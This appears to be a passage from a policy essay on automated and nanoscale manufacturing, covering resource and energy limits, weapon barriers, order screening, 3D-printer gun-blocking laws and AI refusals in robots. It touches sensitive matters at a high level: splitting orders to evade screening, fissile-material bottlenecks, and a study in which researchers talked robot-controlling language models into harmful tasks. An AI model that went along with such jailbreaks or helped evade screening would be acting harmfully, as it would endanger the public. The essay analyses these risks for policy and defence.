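Better calculations might save more time than faster microscopes. When CBN's carbon tool pulls away from bare silicon, either of two bonds can break. Blue and colleagues calculated that the bonds' strengths differ by only about half a percent, which was too close to predict which would break, so they had to find out by experiment. If AI could predict such reactions reliably, researchers could try thousands of tools on a computer and make only the best few. Drexler also suggested designing products and writing the control software before the factory exists. AI could do much of that work now, so the designs would be ready when a factory was.

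Experiments would still set a minimum time, because somebody has to synthesise each new molecule, clean and cool the equipment, and find out why a result differs from the prediction. AI that can do all of a scientist's thinking could probably compress decades of this work into years, but it might find along the way that a fast, reliable factory isn't possible.

Most of the people Open Philanthropy interviewed thought that anyone watching the field closely would see dangerous capabilities coming, unless a government developed them in secret. Likely signs would include tools that reload themselves, machines that work at room temperature and the first device that builds another device. Phoenix thought a government could make a secret project harder to notice by hiring competent but little-known chemists and physicists, because people would notice if famous ones stopped publishing. If AI did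 most of the research, the government would need to hire fewer scientists.

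## Materials, energy and time: the limits that remain

A nanofactory that met all of Drexler's targets would still need feedstock and power. These needs can limit how large an industry grows, or they can stop someone from making a particular object. For example, a country that had no cocoa and couldn't trade for any could double its factories every year and never make a chocolate bar. A bad cocoa harvest reduces the amount of chocolate the world can make, but someone who wants one bar can still get it. Similarly, some people may be unable to make some weapons even if industry never runs short of minerals, and a shortage that holds back a whole industry may not stop a person who wants only one weapon.

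### Copper, oil and the size of industry

Binder expects shortages of raw materials to slow an automated economy only slightly. Mining makes up about 1 percent of output, so tripling its costs would use up only about another 2 percent.

An appendix to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* covers the metals one by one. Copper is probably the most important constraint. The ore mined in 1900 was about 2 percent copper, and today's is about 0.5 percent. Each time the percentage halves, miners have to dig and crush twice as much rock for the same amount of metal. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's buildings and machines would require mining about that much again.

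| Size of the world economy | Copper content of the ore | Equipment needed per tonne of copper |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 0.5% | 1 |
| Twice as large | 0.37% | 1.4 times as much |
| Five times as large | 0.25% | 2 times as much |
| Ten times as large | 0.15% | 3.3 times as much |

Below a concentration of about 0.1 percent, copper no longer forms separate grains that a mill can pick out. Its atoms sit inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting them takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Manufacturers would probably switch most wiring to aluminium, which makes up about 8 percent of the Earth's crust, before copper had to be mined from such rock. An aluminium wire needs 1.6 times the cross-sectional area to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much.

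Binder estimates that costlier mining of all minerals would cut the growth rate from about 0.79 to 0.77 a year, adding about eight days to each doubling. Some metals could still be a problem. One reader calculated that extracting today's output of gold and silver from ordinary rock would cost more than the economy produces. People would use much less of both at that price, but electronics makers need some gold.

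Cheap oil would run out first. Oil companies have already extracted about half of what they can recover, and roughly 1,500 billion barrels remain. Binder estimates that doubling the world's stock of buildings and equipment would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and that a fivefold increase would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion, more than remains. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times as large. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate. If the economy ran on solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at today's costs, output would double about every two years rather than every year. Electricity supply would still take about four years to double the first time and two years the second.

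### Thirteen doublings

Sunlight sets a more distant limit. According to Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, the world produces 633 exajoules of energy a year from coal, oil, gas and uranium. That is an average of about 20 terawatts, or 20 trillion watts. The Earth absorbs about 121,000 terawatts of sunlight. The number of doublings between the two is

log₂(121,000 ÷ 20) ≈ 12.6

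Energy use could therefore double between twelve and thirteen times before reaching the limit. At the average growth rate of the past 60 years, a little over 2 percent a year, that would take about 400 years. If energy use doubled every year, it would take less than 13 years.

Nobody could capture all that sunlight, so growth would have to stop earlier. Binder estimates that covering all the world's land with solar panels would provide about 6,000 terawatts, which is about eight doublings away. Heat is another limit, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate when this heat would make the Earth's surface hot enough to boil water, but growth would have to stop long before then. After six doublings, energy use would equal 1 percent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. If that energy came from fuels or nuclear fusion, it would warm the planet by about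 0.7°C, and by more once ice had melted and the rest of the climate had responded.

These ceilings would eventually stop an industrial explosion, but they hardly limit arms production, and an arms race would become ruinously dangerous long before sunlight or iron ran short. Six doublings would give the world about 60 times as much energy as it uses now, but today's supply is already enough for a huge arsenal. Making a million tonnes of steel, about the weight of ten of the largest aircraft carriers, takes roughly one fifty-thousandth of the energy the world uses in a year. During the Second World War the United States put about two-fifths of its output into the war, and a modern government could do the same without any new technology.

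### Why robots can't assemble uranium

A missing ingredient can stop someone from making a particular object, however rich the economy is. Chemical reactions and machines, even atomically precise ones, only rearrange atoms. Changing one element into another takes a nuclear reaction, and a nuclear reactor is the only practical way to do that in quantity.

Fissile material is the clearest example. Uranium ore is not especially scarce. Nachtrieb and Smith list world resources of 10.7 million tonnes and consumption of 59,000 tonnes a year, so the known supply would last about 180 years at the present rate. But fewer than one in a hundred atoms of natural uranium are fissile, and a weapon needs material in which most of them are. The fissile and ordinary atoms are isotopes, atoms of the same element that differ slightly in weight. They behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so ordinary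 chemistry separates them very poorly. An enrichment plant relies on a weight difference of just over 1 percent. Each pass separates the atoms only a little, so the plant has to repeat the process many times.

Plutonium is almost absent from nature, so someone has to make it from uranium in a reactor and then extract it from the dangerously radioactive used fuel. Robots could handle the fuel, but they would still need the uranium and the reactor.

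Both materials therefore depend on an industrial chain that starts with a particular ore. The 180-year supply is useful to a company planning power stations, but it doesn't help a would-be bomb-maker without an enrichment plant.

### Could an automated industry make its own?

An automated industry might be able to mine and process the ore itself. This is realistic for a state, because most of the cost of fissile material, as at Oak Ridge, has been labor and machinery that automation would make cheap. Energy is already much less of a barrier than it was, since modern enrichment plants use only a few percent of the electricity that the main wartime method needed for the same result.

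Arms-control specialists worry about 3D printing for a similar reason. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023), the main concern is that printing could make it easier to produce enrichment machinery or better missiles, not that it would make the weapon itself easier to get. Kelley found that printing would give a secret bomb-maker little help with the scarce materials. A large automated industry, however, could build the mines and plants that produce them.

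A state with such an industry but no good uranium deposit could buy ore or process poorer rock at a higher cost. It would still need time to build and run the plants, and other governments might notice and try to stop it. Automation would remove much of the expense, but the state would still need a whole industry.

That need stops a small group. Ordinary rock contains about three grams of uranium per tonne. A group without a proper deposit would have to process more than 300,000 tonnes of rock to get one tonne of uranium, and over 99 percent of it would be the wrong isotope. The group would then need a working enrichment plant or reactor. Even the imaginary workshop that grew from 100 kilograms to 135 tonnes in a year would be much too small for this. The group could avoid the work by stealing or buying material that a state had already produced, but cheaper robots wouldn't make that material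 less closely guarded.

### The least energy that will do

Energy requirements can come from physics or just from current methods. Aluminium smelting is close to its physical limit. Separating the aluminium in the ore from oxygen takes at least 29 megajoules per kilogram of metal, whatever the method. Smelters today use about 54 megajoules per kilogram (15 megawatt-hours per tonne), so a perfect smelter would save a little under half. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, Binder's estimate of how fast growth could be with more advanced technology, puts the best iron and aluminium plants within about a factor of two of the minimum, a gap that decades of effort have barely narrowed.

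The minimum applies to making aluminium from ore. Melting down old window frames takes only about 5 percent as much energy, because a smelter has already broken the bonds. A weapons maker with access to scrap or finished metal can avoid this part of the barrier.

Copper is different because its usual ores give off energy when they react with oxygen, so in theory making copper from them could produce more energy than it used. In practice, miners have to process about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal, and crushing that rock takes far more energy than the chemistry does. A better way to separate the copper-bearing grains from the rock could save a lot of energy. But a large gap between theory and practice doesn't guarantee that anyone will close it. Titanium makers still use the same energy-intensive process because every attempt to replace it has failed.

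Solar power has much more room for improvement. A solar farm today takes about a year to generate as much energy as it took to build, mostly because manufacturers make the panels thick and tough enough to last 25 years. Durability would matter little in an economy that doubled every few months, so Binder designed a thin plastic panel that would last one year, using Anthropic's AI model Claude to help work out the details. The system, including batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, would take about ten days to generate the energy used to build it. After allowing for delays and the factories that make the system, he calculates that it could double in about 16 days.

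The design includes solar cells that nobody yet makes on a large scale and a battery catalyst tested for only hundreds of hours. It also covers only the energy supply, and Binder thinks that complex machines such as robots and chips could hold back the rest of the economy. But it shows that treating the energy now needed to make a product as a physical limit can be misleading.

### Things that take time

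Some processes take a long time even with plenty of workers and machines. In the table, the figures for sunrise, copper, porcelain and steel come from *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, which assumes that robots never delay a process. Those for concrete and chips are typical of industry today.

| Process | Time | What sets the time | Could engineers shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting up a new solar field | Up to a day | The sun has to rise | No |
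| Refining copper with electricity | 7 days | A stronger current makes the metal grow unevenly | Partly, by making thinner plates |
| Firing porcelain | 1 day | Pieces crack if they heat or cool too fast | Yes, for thin pieces such as tiles |
| Cooling cast steel in air | 18 hours | Heat has to escape from the middle | Often, by using water |
| Curing concrete to its rated strength | 28 days | Cement reacts slowly with water | Partly, since warmth speeds up the reaction |
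| Making an advanced chip | About 3 months | The chip goes through a thousand or more steps | Partly, since much of the time is waiting |

The month that builders usually allow for concrete to harden is partly a convention. Factories that make concrete beams warm them with steam, which can make them strong enough to lift the next day. Chips also spend much of their three months in production waiting in queues, because the machines are so expensive that manufacturers keep them constantly busy. A manufacturer can move an urgent batch ahead of the others and finish it much sooner. With cheaper machines, it could leave some idle and shorten the wait for every batch. It would still have to do the steps in order, because each layer of a chip sits on the one below.

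Cooling has a stricter limit, because adding robots doesn't make heat travel faster from the middle of an object to its surface. If the object is twice as thick, the heat takes about four times as long to get out. Large telescope mirrors can take months to cool because glass cracks or distorts if some parts cool much faster than others. An engineer can shorten this time by designing the mirror with thin ribs instead of solid glass.

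Extra machines let a factory make more objects, but they don't shorten these steps. If a product needs ten steps that each take a week, and each step needs the result of the one before, an individual and a superpower both wait ten weeks for the first product, though the superpower can have a million ready that day.

Process times matter less to the growth of a whole economy than they might seem to. Binder found that even if materials spent 12 extra days in transit or storage at every stage of his solar supply chain, the energy system could still double in about a month or less. A weapons maker that has to learn from its failures loses more time. The delay alone rarely stops a patient one, but it gives other people longer to discover the project.

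### Ukraine's drones and China's magnets

Small drones need some parts that almost anyone can make and others that few countries can. At the start of Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine imported nearly all its drones fully assembled from China. Manufacturers in Ukraine now do the final assembly of 99 percent of the country's drones, according to an interview in ChinaTalk's *How Ukraine Scaled to Millions of Drones*. Production has risen from about 3,000 drones in early 2022 to some four million FPV drones alone, which pilots steer using live video from the drone.

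Many of the parts still come from abroad. Savchii, Kostiuk and colleagues interviewed manufacturers and military workshops in late 2025 for the industry group IRON and the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian defence research centre. They estimated how much of each component Ukrainian companies make and how much they could make a year later.

| Component | Made in Ukraine | Possible within a year | Important inputs from abroad |
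|---|---|---|---|
| Frames | 85% | 100% | Carbon fibre |
| Radio control links | 70% | 100% | Chips, circuit boards |
| Flight and speed controllers | 25% | 75% | Chips, circuit boards |
| Thermal cameras | 14% | 90% | Sensors, lenses |
| Motors | 12% | 50% | Magnets, bearings |

The estimates are rough because they rely on manufacturers' reports of their own output. They also overstate Ukraine's self-sufficiency, because a motor that a Ukrainian company builds around Chinese magnets counts as Ukrainian. Similarly, battery makers assemble packs in Ukraine, but most of the cells come from China.

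The dependence is falling, though analysts measure it in different ways. FDD (2025), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research group, reports that China supplied 97 percent of Ukraine's drone-related imports by value in the first year of the war and about 89 percent in early 2024. Those figures exclude what Ukraine makes itself. By June 2026 Chinese parts made up as much as 40 percent of the components at some companies, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's arms makers reveal the defense sector's most critical shortage* (2026). Fulco's *Ukraine Cuts Chinese Drone Dependence, But Critical Gaps Remain* describes a drastic reduction since 2022, but adds that some essential parts are still hard to replace in the quantities and at the prices Ukraine needs. In August 2026 Ukraine reportedly obtained an exemption from European Union rules to keep buying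 Chinese components (CNA, *Europe's race to arm Ukraine exposes how hard it is to build*, 2026).

This gives China a lot of influence over the war. RUSI (2025), a paper from a British defence institute, found that China was restricting or closely checking Ukraine's access to permanent magnets, and had also limited exports of germanium, which thermal sensors need. Russia has the same weakness. CSIS's *The Drone Supply Chain War* traces materials or components in nearly every drone on both sides to Chinese factories and refineries. A Pentagon official quoted by the Kyiv Independent thought China could shut down the worldwide drone industry for a year.

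Much of this dependence comes from cost. Savchii and colleagues found that motor makers lacked money more than technical ability, and that Chinese companies charged less because they produced much more. Ukrainian manufacturers need large orders before they can lower their prices, but their current prices keep them from winning those orders. Tax and customs rules also favour some imported parts. Automated factories would help, because cheap labor and machinery would let a smaller producer compete.

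Magnets are harder to replace. The strongest ones contain rare earths, a group of metals that are less rare than their name suggests. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* puts world reserves at more than 90 million tonnes and production at about 390,000 tonnes a year. But magnets for high temperatures also need dysprosium, which makes up only a small share of the rare earths in any deposit and comes mainly from southern China and Myanmar. A fast-growing economy might have to mine and process 50 to 100 tonnes of material for each tonne of dysprosium it needs. Manufacturers can make magnets from common materials instead, but these hold about a tenth as much magnetic energy. The motors would have to be heavier, which is a serious drawback in anything that flies.

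Chips contain only small amounts of material, but making them takes some of the most specialised factories in the world. A country without such factories can't quickly replace a supplier that cuts it off, and often can't easily switch to a different chip. RBC-Ukraine reports that replacing a single component can mean retesting a drone, adapting its software and adjusting production.

The same shortages would hardly affect someone who wanted only one drone. A hobbyist can buy four motors in a shop, but building four million such drones takes 16 million motors. A Ukrainian executive told RBC-Ukraine that in wartime a manufacturer has to be able to get a part steadily and in large quantities, not just once. Reliance on imported parts therefore limits how many drones an army can build but does little to stop a small group from building a few. Fissile material is different because the hard part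 is getting enough for the first weapon.

### Which weapons would lose their barriers

The table ranks broad classes of weapon from those limited mostly by labor, skill and tooling to those limited most by materials and energy. The ranking is a rough judgement, and the classes in the middle could easily change places.

| Class of weapon | Labor, skill and tooling | Materials and energy |
|---|---|---|
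| Biological weapons | Nearly the whole barrier, and most of it is skill | Very little, apart from the organism itself |
| Home-made guns | Most of the barrier, mainly tooling and practice | Common metals and plastics, plus ammunition |
| Chemical weapons | Most of the barrier, mainly skill and suitable equipment | Common elements, but governments control some ingredients |
| Small armed drones | Low for assembly, high for chips and motors | Magnets, battery cells and explosives |
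| Tanks, warships and large missiles | Very high, since they need a whole industry | Large amounts of metal and energy, and some special alloys |
| Nuclear weapons | Very high, for both the material and the weapon | Uranium ore, and a long chain of processing to make it usable |

The order reflects the kind of barrier each weapon has, not how hard it is to make. Biological weapons come first because living things grow from common nutrients and need little energy. Aum Shinrikyo had money and equipment and still failed to make one that worked. But if machines replaced the skill this takes, someone trying to make a biological weapon would face fewer physical limits than someone trying to make any of the others.

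The amount of labor needed to make a weapon is a poor guide to who would benefit from automating its production. Robots would save far more work on a warship than on a home-made gun, but a small group that wanted a warship would still need a shipyard and thousands of tonnes of steel.

New designs could also change the order. Engineers might design a lighter motor that needs no rare earths, or replace a weapon that uses scarce materials with an equivalent made entirely from common elements. A nuclear weapon would still need fissile material.

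Controls on materials will therefore keep working much better for uranium, which few people need, than for sugar, salt and ordinary laboratory supplies. If machines take over the skilled work, whoever controls the machines will have to provide the main protection against the weapons at the top of the table.

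## Ownership and refusal: who can use the machines, and for what

If machines supply the labor, skill and tooling, someone who wants a weapon made of common materials needs only a design and a machine that will make it. The main barrier is then getting access to such a machine. Residents of a city already rely on a similar barrier with locksmiths, who could open most front doors but are trusted to ask whose house it is first.

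How well such a barrier works depends on who owns the machines. A few governments or large companies might own all of them and sell only finished goods, much as Boeing and Airbus build most large airliners and sell them complete. An owner might instead rent out machines over the internet and let customers send in their own designs, as cloud laboratories do. Or people might own machines at home and run them with software that anyone can copy and change, as many hobbyists do with 3D printers.

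If a few large owners control the machines, they can stop almost all outsiders from using them to make dangerous things. But only a government can easily stop the owners themselves, and the owner may be the government. A rental company sees each order before the machine starts, so it can refuse the job and record who asked. Nobody checks what a person makes on a private machine unless the police investigate. Ownership of a technology can also spread from a few people to many. The number of 3D printers worldwide has grown from about 30,000 in 2012 to more than 3 million, according to an industry estimate in Lieb (2026), *First-of-its-kind law in New York could block 3D printers from making guns*.

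### Checking customers and their orders

Companies that make DNA to order have been screening the longest. An industry group introduced a system in 2009, and the US health department published recommendations in 2010, according to EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025). A company checks that the customer is legitimate, then compares the order with known dangerous sequences. The department strengthened its guidance in 2023 and widened the definition of a dangerous sequence.

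Orders to cloud laboratories are harder to screen than DNA orders. Software can compare a DNA sequence with a list, but a laboratory order is a series of steps such as mixing, heating and measuring, most of which also appear in harmless work. Any danger lies in how the steps fit together. *Biosafety Cloud Lab Compliance Screener* (Gault, 2026) describes a prototype, built at a hackathon, that converts a customer's instructions into a map of the whole experiment and applies safety rules to that map. It is only a proof of concept, but the approach makes sense. It would still miss the purpose of a job if the customer split the work among several suppliers, because each supplier would see an ordinary fragment.

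Content checks also depend on somebody knowing what a dangerous order looks like. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) argues that filters suit biology badly because nobody can yet reliably predict what a new biological design will do. For AI protein-design tools, it proposes checking users instead, through a three-tier system modelled on banks' anti-money-laundering rules. The same approach could work for rented laboratories. It would keep out people with no good reason to use one, but it couldn't detect the intentions of someone with real qualifications. Aum Shinrikyo's head of biological weapons had studied virology at doctoral level and might well have passed.

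Having many suppliers also weakens screening, because a dangerous customer needs only one to accept the order. If ten companies each independently have a 90 percent chance of refusing an order, the chance that all ten refuse is only 35 percent. That chance would be much higher if the first company to refuse warned the others. Banks do something similar when they report suspicious payments to a central office, which can notice patterns that no single bank could see. Laboratories would find this harder, because their customers pay them partly to keep research secret.

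Screening at cloud laboratories was still patchy in 2025. *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* (Brockmann, Héau and Maletta, 2025) found that new biotechnology companies often knew much less about export controls than established ones did. Governments wrote those controls mainly for goods, and it is often unclear how they apply to a customer who sends instructions abroad and gets data back. Brockmann, Héau and Maletta thought that a laboratory would usually help with only a few steps of a weapons program, but that limited screening might not deter a determined customer who could hide their identity and intentions.

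Bills in both houses of the US Congress would create a national network of cloud laboratories for researchers, according to *Cloud LAB Act* (2026), a summary by NSCEB, a congressional commission on biotechnology. A public network would let more people use automated equipment, but the government could also set one screening standard for all the network's laboratories.

### Printers that refuse to print guns

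In 2026 New York and California became the first US states to pass laws aimed at making 3D printers block attempts to print guns. New York's governor signed its law in May. California's governor signed its law on September 26, as part of a package described in *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence* (Governor of California, 2026). Neither law requires printers to block anything yet. The table draws on the New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) and *Three-dimensional printers* (2026) for the New York statute, and on GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026) for the California bill.

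| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 3D printers and computer-controlled cutting machines | 3D printers |
| Who judges whether blocking is feasible | A working group of experts, with a year to report | ASTM International, which sets industry standards, and then the state |
| Time for the state to write rules | 9 months after the group's recommendations | 24 months after the state finds that a suitable standard exists |
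| Ban on selling printers without blocking | 1 year after the rules | 1 year after the rules |
| If blocking is not feasible | No rules until the group decides that it is | The state can stop checking for a standard in July 2029 |

New York's ban will start in mid-2029, about three years after the law took effect, if officials use all the time the law gives them, including 90 days to set up the working group. California's could start in mid-2030 if a standard exists by July 2027 and the state takes its full two years. An earlier version of the California bill set a fixed date of December 2029 and made it a crime to disable the blocking software to make guns. Successive summaries in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) show that legislators dropped both provisions before passing the bill. In *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, Stevenson (2026) predicts that ASTM will never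 publish a standard because reliable detection is impossible, which would leave the law without effect.

The software would compare each new design's shape with a library of known gun parts and reject close matches. Lieb quotes an employee of a company that sells such technology, who says shape search is mature and ready for this job. The company has an interest in saying so, but software that finds similar shapes does exist. Telling what a part is for from its shape is harder. A critic at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, told Lieb that harmless pipes might look like gun parts, and that a wall hanger might resemble a device that turns a gun into a machine gun. The filter would also be weakest against new designs, because nobody would have added them to the library.

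Even a good filter would produce many false alarms, because gun parts are such a small share of what people print. The world has 3 million printers. Suppose, for illustration, that each does one job a day, that one job in 100,000 is a gun part, and that the filter catches 90 percent of gun parts and wrongly rejects one harmless job in 1,000. Each day it would stop 27 gun parts and about 3,000 harmless objects. A stricter filter would catch a few more gun parts but reject many more harmless jobs.

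A printer filter also has to run on a machine owned by the person it is meant to stop. A cloud laboratory can keep its screening software on its own computers, but a printer's owner has physical access to the whole machine. The laws apply to future sales, and Udinmwen (2026), in *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*, notes that California exempts existing machines. The head of the Association of 3D Printing told Lieb that his group supports the legislation even though "it's not going to work".

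For supporters, the filter only has to stop some people. The campaign group Everytown told Lieb that printing lets people who can't legally buy guns, such as children and convicted felons, get them anyway. Some of them would probably give up if a new printer refused a file they had downloaded. *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* suggests that the laws could also have effects outside New York and California, because the two states are so large that manufacturers might change their printers for every market. But EFF argues that most gun violence involves commercially made guns, and that the rules would let manufacturers collect users' data and restrict what people do with their own machines. New York did drop a plan to require face-to-face sales for all printers and cutting machines.

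Printer blocking would therefore be most effective against casual users. It would be a poor last defence against someone trying to make a weapon that could kill thousands, who is likely to be patient and determined. New York's law makes an exception for gunsmiths with both state and federal licences, who can ask the attorney general for permission to buy an unblocked printer. This suggests that if a machine were dangerous enough, a state could make everyone apply for a licence instead of trying to recognise dangerous designs.

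### When the AI refuses

An AI that directs a whole workshop has much more information than a printer does. It may have the customer's order, a list of the materials in the room and the plan for fitting the parts together, so it could recognise a weapon even if each part looked harmless. AI companies already train their models to refuse requests for help with weapons and add filters to catch what the models miss.

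Only some parts of a robot's control system can judge whether to refuse a task. In a robot like Figure's, the fast network that moves the body works out only where the hands should go next, so it can't distinguish a bolt for a tractor from one for a missile. The refusal would have to come from the slower network that interprets the instruction, or from a separate model that oversees the whole job. If a customer gives that model one small task at a time and never explains the project, it lacks the information to judge what the work is for, as does a laboratory that is shown only part of an experiment.

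People can also talk some models out of refusing. In 2024 researchers at the University of Pennsylvania got language models that controlled three robots to accept harmful tasks. Developers have improved their defences since, but refusals that work most of the time are weak protection if someone can keep trying. A company that runs the AI on its own servers can notice repeated attempts and close the account, but it can't do this if the customer has a private copy.

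Private copies are, in principle, the biggest weakness of relying on refusals. If a company publishes a robot's control model, or somebody steals it, anyone with a copy can retrain it to accept any job. If that copy can already do skilled work on a machine its owner has, later improvements to the official version's refusals won't affect it. Being able to copy skill as a file would also let a school or clinic use the model without asking the company for permission, and keep using it if the company closed.

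A company can also change the rules for itself. Refusals normally bind its customers, but the people who train the model decide what it refuses. A few large owners could therefore block terrorists effectively and still use the machines to build weapons. One safeguard would be to require several independent people to approve any rule change. That would work only if the machines enforced the requirement and the owner had no unrestricted copies.

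### A factory that can't make everything

In a 2004 paper, Chris Phoenix and Eric Drexler proposed building limits into the nanofactory itself. They argued that nanofactories don't need to move around, live off natural materials or evolve. They wanted governments to ban machines that could copy themselves in the wild. A factory without these abilities can't carry out a dangerous request that depends on them, however it is worded, so the factory doesn't have to recognise the danger.

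This would prevent an accident in which self-copying machines spread out of control, but a stationary factory could still make guns or military drones. Phoenix and Drexler recognised this and thought arms control should deal with it. Drexler later went further and suggested factories that make only a limited range of safe products. Such a factory must also be unable to make an unrestricted factory, or a single improper order would undo all the limits. Someone also has to build the first restricted factories, probably with unrestricted equipment.

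Nobody has built either kind of nanofactory. Both would appeal less to buyers than an unrestricted machine, which might do the work of a whole workshop. The idea might suit more specialized equipment sooner, such as a machine that makes one approved vaccine from sealed cartridges. That machine would be useful in a small hospital and of little interest to a weapons maker.

Phoenix also reversed his earlier view and came to think that secrecy might be more dangerous than openness. In 2014 he told GiveWell that it would be safer for a public community of hobbyists and academics to develop APM than for a secret government program to do it. He expected progress to be more gradual that way, with no military in charge and one country less likely to get far ahead. His model was RepRap, a project started in 2005 to develop a 3D printer that could make its own plastic parts. Open development makes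 it harder for one government to dominate, but it also gives many more people access to the finished technology, which is a separate danger.

### Rulers without workers or soldiers

Binder writes that an automated economy "could be built almost anywhere", so rules in one place may only move it elsewhere. If one US state banned the robots, companies would build in a neighboring state. If the United States and China both agreed to stop, they would still have to keep every other country from importing or developing the robots and the AI. He thinks many countries have enough raw materials to build an enormous industrial base once they no longer need a large workforce.

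That may be true eventually, but it leaves out how a country would get started. The country would need an AI that can operate the machines, and chips to run that AI. Few companies make the best of either. Binder mentions that the US government temporarily put export controls on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's AI model, within days of its release. A government that controls the best models could decide which other countries get an automated industry early, at least until others develop or steal a model that is good enough.

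Binder worries more about what happens inside countries. He argues that governments' need for citizens to pay taxes and serve as soldiers has helped keep rulers accountable. If machines did the work and the fighting, he warns, rulers in every state could ignore the public, as some with large oil revenues already do.

Oil money doesn't always have this effect. Norway became rich from oil and stayed democratic, probably because it had strong courts, parties and a free press before it found oil. The institutions a country has when automation arrives may matter a great deal too. But Norway's government still depended on Norwegians to run the ministries and police the streets. A fully automated state would depend on its people for much less, so the comparison may be too reassuring.

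A ruler who replaced soldiers with robots would also no longer depend on people who can disobey. Troops sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and a coup usually fails if enough of them stay in their barracks. Military robots that refused plainly illegal orders could preserve part of this check on rulers, but only if the person giving the orders could not change the robots' rules. An authoritarian ruler would be very unlikely to accept such robots.

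Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian governments would have a structural advantage in building an automated economy. One possible reason is that they can more easily hold down consumption. On Binder's figures, output doubles every year if a country reinvests everything and every 20 months if it reinvests half. After five years, the first country's output would have grown 32-fold and the second's eightfold. An authoritarian government could also build power stations and mines without waiting for local people to agree.

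Democracies have done some of this too, as the United States did in the Second World War, and voters might accept it again if they felt threatened. Dictators also make large mistakes that nobody dares to correct, and better machines would carry out a bad plan faster. So the advantage for dictatorships is plausible but far from certain. It would be greatest if democracies didn't notice the race until they were several doublings behind.

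Davidson and MacAskill also consider whether having twice a rival's GDP could amount to a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. A rich economy growing at roughly 2.3 percent a year does take about 30 years to double its output. But doubling its factories would not by itself give a country the weapons of 30 years from now, because it would also need new designs. A country whose AI could both invent and build would be much more likely to gain such a lead than one that had only copied its factories.

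### The same machines make masks

A factory that can make drones can usually be adapted to make civilian goods. Binder points out that the machines could build houses and hospitals instead, and thinks they could give everyone the living standard of a wealthy American within a decade or so of full automation. Phoenix thought APM could save many people who now die for lack of existing technologies, since anyone with a desktop factory and feedstock could make what they needed. He also hoped for cheaper solar power and machines to remove carbon from the air.

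Some of these products would protect people directly. In early 2020, when protective equipment ran short, volunteers around the world printed face shields for hospital staff. With better machines, a country could make a good reusable respirator for every citizen. At an assumed price of $20 each, respirators for all eight billion people would cost $160 billion, less than 0.2 percent of a year's world output. Automated factories could make them much cheaper. Sensors could monitor the air and sewage for unfamiliar germs, and clean-air shelters could keep essential workers safe during an outbreak.

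Automated production would also help with vaccines, although it can't remove some delays, such as safety trials, which attackers don't need to run. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators didn't authorise it until December. Much of the time went on trials, in which researchers had to wait for volunteers' immune systems to respond and for enough people to catch the disease. More factories would have produced more doses by December but wouldn't have brought authorisation much closer.

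### Attack or defence?

Phoenix thought nanofactories would make attack much easier than defence, because attackers could make so many different weapons in such quantities. An attacker also chooses the time and place. If a defence stops 99 percent of attacks, the chance that at least one gets through is 10 percent for ten attacks and 95 percent for 300. Stopping 99 percent is excellent if each successful attack destroys one truck, but it leaves a serious problem if a single success kills many thousands of people.

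Phoenix assumes that each new weapon needs its own defence, but some defences work against a whole class of attacks, including ones nobody has thought of yet. A filter that removes tiny particles from the air works on most airborne germs, whether natural or designed, so a defender doesn't have to guess which one is coming. Defenders also have more resources. If money can buy the defence, billions of people who want to live should be able to outspend a few hundred potential attackers by an enormous margin.

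Cheap production helps both attackers and defenders, but it may not help them equally. If an army stops 90 percent of incoming drones, and still stops 90 percent when both sides make ten times as much, ten times as many drones get through. But people need only so many shelters. Once everyone has a place in one that works against a certain weapon, making ten times as many of those weapons adds much less to the number of deaths. So abundance seems to favour the attacker when some fraction of weapons always gets through, and the defender when a fixed amount of equipment protects people well.

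If only governments own the machines, they can organise their citizens' protection, but their rivals are other governments with equally good factories. If everyone has a machine, more people can attack, but communities can also make their own equipment and repair what an attack destroys. Ukraine's volunteer printers were hard to stop because they worked in thousands of homes, and the same dispersion would make an illegal workshop hard to find.

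Phoenix found some hope in the record of older technologies. Biotechnology has many possible dangerous uses that nobody has pursued. Petrol might have sounded frightening before it was sold on street corners, yet its use to start fires has not become a major threat. Most people with access to something dangerous don't use it to hurt anyone, but that is less comforting when a weapon is so destructive that a few exceptions could do enormous harm.

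Timing may be a bigger problem for defenders than cost. Respirators, sensors and shelters have to be in place before an attack, so somebody has to pay for them while they still look unnecessary. The United States was short of masks in 2020 partly because it had not replaced most of those it handed out during the 2009 flu pandemic, even though masks were already cheap.
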